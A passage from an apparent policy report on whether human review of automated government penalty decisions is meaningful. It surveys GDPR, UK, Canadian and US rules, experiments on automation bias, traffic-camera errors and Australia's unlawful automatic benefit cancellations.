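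Missing approvals can also go unnoticed for years. Six companies that had used tax shelters each owed between about $13 million and $200 million, including penalties that the Tax Court had already upheld. When the IRS tried to collect, the companies objected for the first time that no supervisor had approved the penalties, and the IRS could not show that one had. In *Besicorp Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, reproduced on FindLaw, the appeals court left the penalties in place but barred the IRS from collecting them through liens or property seizures. The government can still sue for the money.

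The best figures on compliance come from a related penalty. The IRS can ban people from claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit for two years if they recklessly or intentionally disregarded the rules. In 2013 the Taxpayer Advocate Service reviewed a representative sample of these bans. *Throwing the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, a post on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing, reports that employees had not obtained the required managerial approval in 69 per cent of the cases reviewed. In almost 40 per cent, the IRS had imposed the ban without making the required determination about the person's state of mind. These figures are old, but they show that a written requirement can achieve little if nobody checks whether staff follow it. People on low incomes are also less likely than large companies to have a lawyer who would notice a missing approval.

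None of this shows whether supervisors made better decisions when they did review a penalty. The appeals court in the Battats' case has suggested, plausibly, that agents propose fewer improper penalties when they know someone will check their work. But a supervisor who approves everything without reading it would leave the same paperwork as one who reads every file and agrees. Experiments with human reviewers in other settings are a better guide to what such checks catch.

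Court cases cannot settle the question because there is usually nothing to litigate when a supervisor rejects a weak penalty or an agent decides not to propose one. The Senate bill would require an annual report on the progress and outcome of every penalty assessed in the previous year. The report could show how many penalties fail for lack of approval, but it would omit those that supervisors refused, since the IRS never assesses them.

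## What do current rules demand of the person who reviews an automated decision?

In the United States, a supervisor can approve a tax penalty with an email that gives no reasons. European and British data protection laws are stricter and require that the reviewer have a real chance to change the outcome. But both allow some penalties to take effect before anyone reviews them, and both give companies little protection. Canada has the firmest rule, which requires a human to make the final decision above a set level of impact.

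### Article 22 and its exception for statutes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators treat this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A fine has legal effects, so an agency needs an exception before it can let software fine a person without human involvement.

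The compliance training company VinciWorks lists three exceptions: contractual necessity, authorisation by law and explicit consent. Enforcement agencies depend on authorisation by law, since people don't usually agree to be fined. An EU or national law must authorise the decision and include suitable measures to protect the person's rights and interests. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud and tax evasion monitoring as an example.

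The exception for decisions authorised by statute is looser than those for contract and consent. Under those two, Article 22 itself guarantees the person human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision, whereas under the statutory exception the legislature chooses the safeguards. A parliament could authorise a fully automated fine for late registration, offer an appeal afterwards and reasonably argue that it had complied.

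Where no exception applies, a human must play a real part in the decision. Zwenneblog (2022), a set of Dutch lecture slides, summarises the rule as a ban on merely symbolic involvement. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), issued more practical guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the AP argued in its earlier draft that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. On that view, a reviewer who has the power to refuse but lets obvious errors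 through is not intervening meaningfully.

Article 22 does not require a record of each review. Under the 2018 guidelines, organisations should use their data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's risks, to record how far humans are involved and at what stage. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that this assessment should cover compliance with Article 22 in full. An impact assessment describes how an agency plans to review cases, but it can't show whether an official opened a particular file. Under the GDPR, organisations must also demonstrate that they comply, so an agency with no case records could be unable to prove that its reviewers did anything.

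### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a woman whose loan application was then refused by a lender. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

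The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

This reasoning does not fully apply to a regulator that builds its own model, because the same agency then holds both the score and the case file, but the risk of evasion is much the same. In the case of the taxi operator whose licence an official suspended by approving a draft, a court could well treat the score as the decision if officials suspend nearly everyone the model ranks in the riskiest one per cent and seldom suspend anyone else. The official's approval would then not take the case outside Article 22.

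Targeting tools are easier to defend if a flag leads only to questions. In 2025, Dutch ministers answered parliamentary questions about selection tools at the tax, benefits and customs authorities (Tweede Kamer, 2025). They cited advice from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, that an agency needs no specific statute to select cases automatically if it uses the selection only to judge whether to take steps such as making enquiries. Any consequences for the person must come after manual handling with meaningful human involvement. The AP added that agencies must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically.

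An ordinary inspection visit meets these conditions. A tax authority that froze a refund as soon as its software flagged a return would struggle to meet them, because the taxpayer would already be short of money by the time an official opened the file.

### What the Uber fine says about review

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (the EU's joint body of privacy regulators), Uber's systems suspended drivers temporarily over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the low ratings continued. This happened between 2018 and 2022. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Uber has since stopped the violations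 and appealed.

The decision is weaker authority on rubber-stamping than its size suggests. According to the French regulator, which had received the original complaint, the AP based its finding on the "complete absence of human intervention" (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). The AP therefore did not have to say how much review would have been enough.

In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) considered that review too late because drivers lost income as soon as the software locked them out. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said these decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being". A regulator that automatically suspends a licence and has an official check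 the decision a week later would face the same objection, unless a statute authorised this.

Uber and the AP also disagree about whether software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. The AP found that it did, while Uber says it has never automated permanent deactivations. Uber's appeal on that point will be much stronger if it can produce records of who reviewed those cases and what they considered. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That is about one every three days, so reviewing each case properly would not have taken many staff.

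Dutch courts have come closer to addressing nominal review. In a February 2021 ruling included on Zwenneblog, an Amsterdam court declared Uber's deactivation of several drivers to be automated decision-making. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered deactivations in which Uber said its staff had taken part, and found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. That judgment is a better starting point than the fine for anyone challenging nominal review.

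In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land points out that the AP's analysis would have been different under that text.

### The AI Act leaves out most administrative enforcement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

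Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

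These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

Few enforcement tools will be affected even then. Annex III covers law enforcement, but in the Act that term refers to criminal offences. Under its preamble, tools specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The annex has no general entry for environmental, food or workplace inspection either. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as most software for fixed-formula penalties.

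Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether someone is entitled to essential benefits, or whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that helps an agency stop a family's housing support is therefore high-risk, but one that helps the tax office fine the same family generally isn't. The annex also covers AI that monitors workers or helps decide whether to end their contracts, so a platform like Uber could face stricter design rules for its fraud software than a tax authority does.

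### Britain's test for a meaningful reviewer

Britain has moved from prohibiting most automated decisions to allowing them with safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, and all its data protection provisions are now in force, according to *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator until September 2026.

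Strict conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. An agency may automate other decisions as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So someone fined by software can ask for a human to intervene, but the law does not generally require human involvement before the fine is issued.

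The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is automated analysis or prediction of someone's behaviour or circumstances. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a parallel provision for agencies dealing with crime, uses the same test but applies only to decisions that adversely affect the person.

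Parliament did not define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft for consultation, says that a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
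- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should be meaningfully involved in every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any case arises. The officers' work in Rogers and Shaw, writing the criteria and checking a sample, would therefore not be meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft. By the same reasoning, signing off on the system can't replace reviewing individual cases.

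The draft sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. A well-trained official with full authority who had to clear 300 files in a morning might formally meet most of the listed requirements. The duty to consider the underlying data is the best argument against such a workload, but an agency would have to work out how long that takes.

A more important limit is that the ICO considers a decision to be made by a human if a human set a simple rule in advance and software merely applies it. Its example is a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept. The late-filing penalty looks very similar, since the legislature fixed the date and the amount. On this reading, a person automatically fined £100 for filing late may have no right to human intervention under data protection law, even though the ICO lists issuing a fine among the enforcement actions with legal effects. They would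 have to rely on the ordinary appeal against the penalty.

This makes sense when the only question is whether a return arrived on time. It works less well for a rule like Fresno's, where the city had to infer lawn watering from a meter reading. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) confirms that a system doesn't have to be complex or use AI to fall under the rules, so a British version of the scheme could arguably fall inside or outside them.

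Agencies also have a reason to describe their tools as mere support. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead of automated decision-making. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* reports that the ICO found evidence in recruitment that many of these supposed support tools were making decisions without meaningful human involvement. The British government's public register of algorithmic tools, which had more than 100 entries by November 2025, includes tools for tax investigation and prioritisation. There is no equally direct evidence about how regulators' own tools work in practice, but regulators have the same incentive as employers to call them support.

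The guidance is still provisional. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will inform a later statutory code of practice. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. In mid-November, the Information Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

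### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and took effect in 2019. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, so calling a tool "support" does not avoid it. Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. The score puts the system in one of four levels:

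| Level | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human |

A small late-filing penalty would probably fall under level I or II, because the department can refund it. A long licence suspension could reach level III, since a business that closes during the suspension may not reopen afterwards.

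The department fills in the questionnaire itself and can reduce its own score. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for measures such as consultation and data quality checks, the assessment reduces the impact score by 15 per cent. These measures may be worthwhile, but they do not lessen the effect of a suspended licence on the person who held it. Level III starts just above 50 per cent of the maximum, so a system that starts at 58 per cent would drop to level II, where no human has to make the final decision.

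Departments must publish the results of the assessment and document the system's decisions. The Directive also requires the deputy head, the department's most senior official, to approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a level IV system. Canada therefore requires both approval of the system and a human decision in each case, at least for the systems with the greatest impact. It gives less detail than the ICO about what the person making that decision must know or consider.

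### The American memorandum

The current US rules come from Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They apply to uses that agencies mark as "high-impact" in the federal inventory, meaning that the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact in writing, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide human oversight and accountability suited to the use, and give people access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

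The memorandum does not require a human to make the final decision at any level of impact. It leaves agencies to decide what suitable oversight means for each tool. Because it is internal policy, a person fined by an agency probably could not sue to enforce it.

Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular tool, with a written justification. It is unclear how many agencies met the deadline, and the 2025 inventory can't show this because it covers the period before it. The number of tools covered by the practices depends on how agencies label their own systems.

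### Companies get much less protection

| Rules | When a human must be involved | What that human must be able to do | What the agency must record | Are companies covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | Change the decision after considering the relevant data | The planned human involvement | No |
| EU AI Act | While the system is in use | Understand, override and stop it | System logs | Rarely |
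| UK data protection law | When the person asks, for most automated decisions | Alter the outcome and understand the system | How the human took part, under the draft guidance | No |
| Canadian Directive | At the final decision, from level III | Make the final decision | The impact assessment and the system's decisions | Yes |
| US memorandum | As suits the use | Oversee the system and intervene | The impact assessment and any waivers | Partly |

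Companies commit many of the breaches that regulators pursue. The GDPR and its British counterpart protect individuals, so a company generally can't invoke their rules on automated decisions. If software alone had fined Uber, Article 22 would have given the company no right to a human decision, although it gave one to Uber's drivers. Most of the uses in Annex III of the AI Act also concern individuals.

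The effects can be arbitrary for small businesses. A taxi driver who holds a licence in his own name can rely on data protection law if software suspends it. If his company holds the licence, he probably can't, although he loses the same income. He might argue that the suspension also significantly affects him as an individual, but he would have to persuade a court to look past the company.

The narrow scope is understandable in privacy law, which protects people, not businesses. Large companies can pay lawyers to find a faulty calculation. But a family-run shop that has incorporated to limit its owners' liability also falls outside the scope, and it may not be able to afford lawyers.

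The Canadian and American rules are broader because they govern how agencies behave, regardless of whom a decision affects. Canada's assessment covers the economic interests of "entities" as well as individuals, and the American definition of high-impact AI also mentions entities in listing some of the rights and services at stake. In Europe, a company must rely on administrative law instead. Germany's ban on fully automating discretionary decisions protects companies as well as people, and in Spain any employer, whether a company or an individual, could object to an automated notice. These protections vary by country and by penalty, so a company that operates across Europe may be entitled to a human decision in one state but not in another for much the same breach.

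## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Data protection law requires a reviewer who can change the outcome, but that reviewer may still miss mistakes. In one large experiment, professionals followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice. In New York, reviewers who were supposed to check every camera ticket let through hundreds for legally parked cars. Reviewers in Queensland, by contrast, rejected most of what the software flagged. An agency can't know how many errors its reviewers miss unless it tests them.

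### Experiments on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People fail to act because the software raised no alert, or they follow its advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong. Someone who reviews proposed fines can correct only the second kind, because they never see the breaches the software missed.

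Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. Researchers in the Netherlands showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Participants could still have trusted both sources too much.

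A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, again found no automation bias. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from software or an expert. This tendency to accept advice that fits a stereotype is called selective adherence. When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The repeat took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

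If selective adherence occurs in enforcement, it would be hard to see in an agency's figures, because a reviewer might reject many wrong flags overall but uphold those against the kinds of people they already suspected.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would filter out discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

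About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make them more sceptical than the group with the fair model. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the advice about half the time, so these professionals deferred little to the software.

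Removing the bias from the software reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, since Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. In interviews and workshops, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Officials in an agency judged on how many fines it collects could face a similar conflict.

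Participants chose between applicants online for a few euros, which is different from reviewing a penalty. The generic model also scored higher on the researchers' accuracy measure (about 91 per cent, against under 85 for the fair model), so participants who cared mainly about their payment had some reason to follow it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether reviewers correct unfairness than about whether they notice plain factual errors.

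Newer experiments have not closed this gap. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment, say that few empirical studies compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted decisions. PsyPost reports a randomised experiment on whether teachers in Greece correct a machine's mistakes, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias at the US Military Academy and among the general public. None of these groups issues penalties for a regulator.

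Evidence from policing and the courts is closer to enforcement, and it is mostly discouraging. Green cites research which found that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, but an override does not necessarily correct a mistake. Judges' overrides have led to more detention, and judges have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

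Explanations may not help much either. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. These findings cast doubt on rules that rely on reviewers doing better once they understand the system.

### Traffic cameras

In Baltimore, each red-light ticket included a sworn statement that a police officer had reviewed the images. WBAL-TV's *Dead Baltimore Officer 'Signed' Citations* (2011) reported that about 2,000 of these tickets may have carried the signature of an officer who had died in a car crash the previous September. One was for a violation on 12 January, more than three months after his death. A retired officer who had worked with him recognised the name on an acquaintance's ticket.

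The police blamed a computer glitch at the company that ran the cameras. They said they did not approve tickets in bulk and that their internal copies named the officer who had done each review. If so, a living person checked each ticket and only the signature was wrong. But a driver could not have told from the signature whether anyone had looked at the images, because the false signature looked just like a real one.

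Baltimore's speed camera tickets were supposed to go through several layers of review, but ABA Journal's *Lawyer Plans Court Challenge to $40 Speeding Ticket* describes a lawyer who received one even though, he said, the images clearly showed his car standing at a red light with its brake lights on. When the city relaunched the cameras in 2017, a new vendor added a manual check to the first batch of tickets, but the batch then went through twice. The mistake sent duplicate tickets worth nearly $39,000 to 962 people, according to the Associated Press' *New speed camera vendor issues $39K in duplicate tickets in Baltimore* (2017).

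We can learn more about what reviewers miss from New York's errors. AI cameras on the city's buses spot vehicles blocking bus lanes, and a city employee is supposed to watch each video before the city issues a ticket. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reported that about 3,800 tickets on two routes were wrong. More than 870 went to legally parked vehicles because the software's map did not include their parking spaces. The city sent the others during a warning period, when drivers should not have been fined.

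A reviewer could have caught the parking errors by looking carefully. One driver pointed out that the photograph on his ticket showed his car in a legal space. A ticket issued during the warning period could be wrong even if the video showed a real violation, so to catch those errors a reviewer needed to know the date fines were due to start on that route.

The city has not explained why its reviewers missed the errors. Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers who block bus lanes*, reports that the vendor called the problem a configuration issue that had nothing to do with the AI. Human review is supposed to catch configuration mistakes too, so the reviewers' failure still needs explaining, though the vendor may be right about the cause. The share of errors the reviewers missed is also unclear, because nobody has published how many wrong tickets they stopped.

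Queensland publishes better figures. The Australian state uses cameras and image-recognition software to find drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. The vendor's staff check each case that the software flags, and two officials at the state revenue office then review each one that remains. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024:

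| Stage | Number | Share that went on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Potential offences reviewed by officials | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | |

The software can assess the same photograph twice, once for phones and once for seatbelts, so the first figure is not a count of photographs. The fines include some that the state later withdrew.

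The vendor's staff dropped about 19 in 20 of the cases they saw, and about one in six of the cases that reached officials did not end in a fine, so these reviewers were clearly not approving everything. The audit office says the large number of vendor reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. The early stages also leave officials with a manageable average of about 375 potential offences a day.

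The figures do not show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. The transport department runs weekly audits to check that the software's results match human assessments. These audits can expose software errors, but they miss any mistake the human reviewer also makes. The audit office found that the department had not done a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), the Auditor-General called keeping humans in the loop an important control and said that agencies must train staff to check a system's inputs and outputs.

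### Fifty seconds per case

Suppose an agency's software proposes 5,000 penalties a day, and its ten reviewers each spend seven hours a day on cases. They have about 50 seconds per case, assuming they never take a break, discuss a case or open a second file.

A reviewer may be able to see in fifty seconds whether a driver is holding a phone, but needs longer to read a taxi operator's complaints file and decide whether he is fit to hold a licence. If each case took ten minutes, the same ten people could review 420 cases a day, and the agency would need about 120 reviewers to handle all 5,000.

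New York's traffic cameras, including those for speeding and red lights, issue more than 40,000 violations a day. At 50 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 80 people working seven hours a day. The city says a person reviews every violation but declined to tell NBC New York how many people do this work.

Suppose 4 per cent of the notices proposed by the agency's software are wrong. Over 20 working days the software proposes 100,000 notices, so 4,000 are wrong. If the reviewers catch 30 per cent of those, they stop 1,200 and the other 2,800 go out.

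The reviewers helped 1,200 people, but the agency could have helped slightly more without any reviewers by reducing the software's error rate from 4 per cent to 2.7 per cent. A single software correction for an error like New York's incomplete map prevents every later ticket of that kind, while reviewers have to notice the mistake in each case.

A second reviewer helps only if the two tend to miss different errors. If the second also caught 30 per cent of the remaining errors, wrong notices would fall from 2,800 to 1,960. If both looked at the same video and neither knew about the warning period, the number would stay at 2,800.

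### Green's case against relying on review

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that provide for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people cannot reliably carry out the oversight assigned to them.

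His deeper objection is that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt bad software. Officials can answer worries about errors by pointing to the reviewer, so they never have to show that the tool is good enough to use. In the example above, review looks beneficial if the agency would have sent the notices anyway. But if the agency launched the system only because it could promise that a person would check every notice, the promise led to 2,800 wrong notices.

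Review can also shift the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the two officers could have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, since they had chosen to use the system. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

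Green wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they use it. If they plan to rely on human review, they would have to show that the review works, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body, such as a city council, would have to approve the justification. The agency would then keep monitoring how its staff use the tool. None of the policies in his survey required such tests of people and software together before deployment.

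This proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is sensible because the agency controls the software, the caseload and the records. Testing would take time and money, and a laboratory test could overstate how well reviewers perform, because they may be more careful when they know they are being watched. Green's monitoring requirement partly addresses this problem, since it could detect whether reviewers become less careful after months of routine cases.

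Parts of his argument apply less well to simple penalties. He stresses that agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than people do, so it is odd to ask those people to check its predictions. That is a strong point about risk scores, but a person with a clear picture and enough time can judge whether a parked car is inside a marked bay at least as well as a camera can.

### When review can work

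Reviewers sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of the mistakes made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse, a finding Green acknowledges. It probably helped that the staff could consider the allegation itself as well as the score. The study also cites earlier research in which time pressure made people rely more on software and having to answer to others made them rely on it less.

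An article in The Parliament Magazine takes a similar middle position. It points out that drivers have taken over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations and that chatbot users easily spot false statements. But in the article's own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and repeated use. The article calls for the EU to make tests of human oversight mandatory. Walter (2023) adds that if the tests show that oversight fails to prevent harm, nobody should rely on it. This is close to Green's view, although he would presume that review fails until an agency proves otherwise.

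An agency can test its reviewers by seeding their queue with cases it already knows are wrong. If reviewers stop 60 of 200 seeded cases, their catch rate is about 30 per cent, give or take six points. The agency has to make the seeded cases look like real ones and remove them before any notices go out. Seeding is more informative than counting how often reviewers disagree with the software, because reviewers may rightly accept nearly everything from a very accurate camera, and they may reject many cases for bad reasons.

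Seeding can measure only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. An agency that did not know its map was missing some parking spaces would not have seeded that mistake. To find such errors, it would also need to have someone investigate a random sample of approved cases from scratch, using evidence the software never had. For a bus-lane ticket, this could mean visiting the street and checking when enforcement began.

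The same kind of evidence would improve everyday review. New York's reviewers could see the parking map and the start date for fines beside the video. The official reviewing the taxi operator could read the complaints and write down a provisional view before seeing the score or the draft finding. Green notes that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion can improve the result.

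Each reviewer also needs fewer cases. An agency can achieve this by hiring more people, proposing fewer penalties or using software to discard weak cases first, as Queensland does. It could also send people only the cases that the software flags as uncertain, but this would not have helped in New York, where the software had no basis for flagging a ticket that matched its incorrect map.

Even excellent reviewers could not fix a bad rule. Someone checking Fresno's water fines could have confirmed that a household used more than 300 gallons in an hour, but could not have changed the threshold or the assumption that the water was going on a lawn. Green's requirement to justify the system in advance covers these choices.

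## Where was the decision made when automated penalties went wrong?

Benefit agencies also enforce rules, by stopping or reclaiming money when they think someone has broken a condition of payment. Of all the cases where automated penalties went wrong, theirs have the fullest public record, because inquiries and courts have obtained the internal emails and legal advice behind them.

In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, officials decided whether jobseekers had an excuse and software then cancelled the payments of those who didn't, but nobody decided whether cancelling was the right response. In Australia's earlier Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, much of the harm came from rules that a careful official would also have applied. Michigan's unemployment agency had both problems.

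### Demerits and penalties

Since July 2018, Australians on unemployment benefits have collected demerit points when they miss a compulsory task, such as an appointment or a job search, without a valid reason. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the payments agency, Services Australia, assesses people with five demerits to see whether they can do what their job plan requires. If it finds that they can, they enter the "Penalty Zone". They lose a week's payment for the first failure there without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, they lose the payment altogether, wait four weeks and have to apply again.

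Most recipients get less than A$840 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978. Four weeks without the payment can therefore mean missing the rent.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the computer system. Private employment firms, called providers, arrange the appointments and record the failures. Services Australia officials decide whether someone in the Penalty Zone had a reasonable excuse. Under section 6A, the software's decisions count as decisions of DEWR's Secretary.

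### From "must" to "may"

The original law said that if a jobseeker had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse, the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment. An official questioned the jobseeker and recorded the finding, and the software then cancelled the payment immediately. This was consistent with that law, because an official who had rejected the excuse had no power to be lenient.

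On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". The official now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response to the person's failure. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

Officials continued to record that there was no reasonable excuse, and the unchanged software still cancelled payments immediately. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system constrained officials from using the new discretion, and that they did not consider it anyway. Its *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people by July 2024.

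These officials exercised judgement. Over the same period they investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27 per cent of them after talking to the jobseeker. The most common reasons were that a medical condition had prevented the person from complying or that they had confused one requirement with another. An official who rejected an excuse had to record the reason and supporting evidence, then phone the jobseeker to explain the outcome.

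The process would have passed many tests of human involvement, because a trained official had the power to prevent the penalty, often used it and wrote down why. But since the amendment, finding no reasonable excuse had been only the first half of the decision. Services Australia's template letter gives the lack of a reasonable excuse as the reason for cancellation, which accurately states what the official found but does not explain why the payment had to stop.

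### What each team assumed

DEWR's policy staff thought the amendment would give existing practice a better legal basis. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. Neither team asked how an official could exercise discretion when the software cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded the failure. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

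When Services Australia saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, it wanted more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting with DEWR as "critically important". After the agencies met on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia expected no impact. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the government introduced the bill a month later. Services Australia could not produce any record of how it had reached its conclusion about the bill's impact.

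The people in these exchanges thus decided, a year before the amendment took effect, to keep cancelling automatically, believing they were changing nothing. There is no sign that anyone approved the software as consistent with the new wording. A system sign-off at that point would have helped only if the person signing had compared the statute with the screens that officials used.

Later checks missed the problem because they relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested new software releases against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that these tests also checked compliance with the law. Services Australia did consider in its quality checks whether legislation supported each decision, but it believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Seeding the officials' queue with known errors would not have helped either, because whoever wrote the test cases would have marked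 "no excuse, so cancel" as the right answer.

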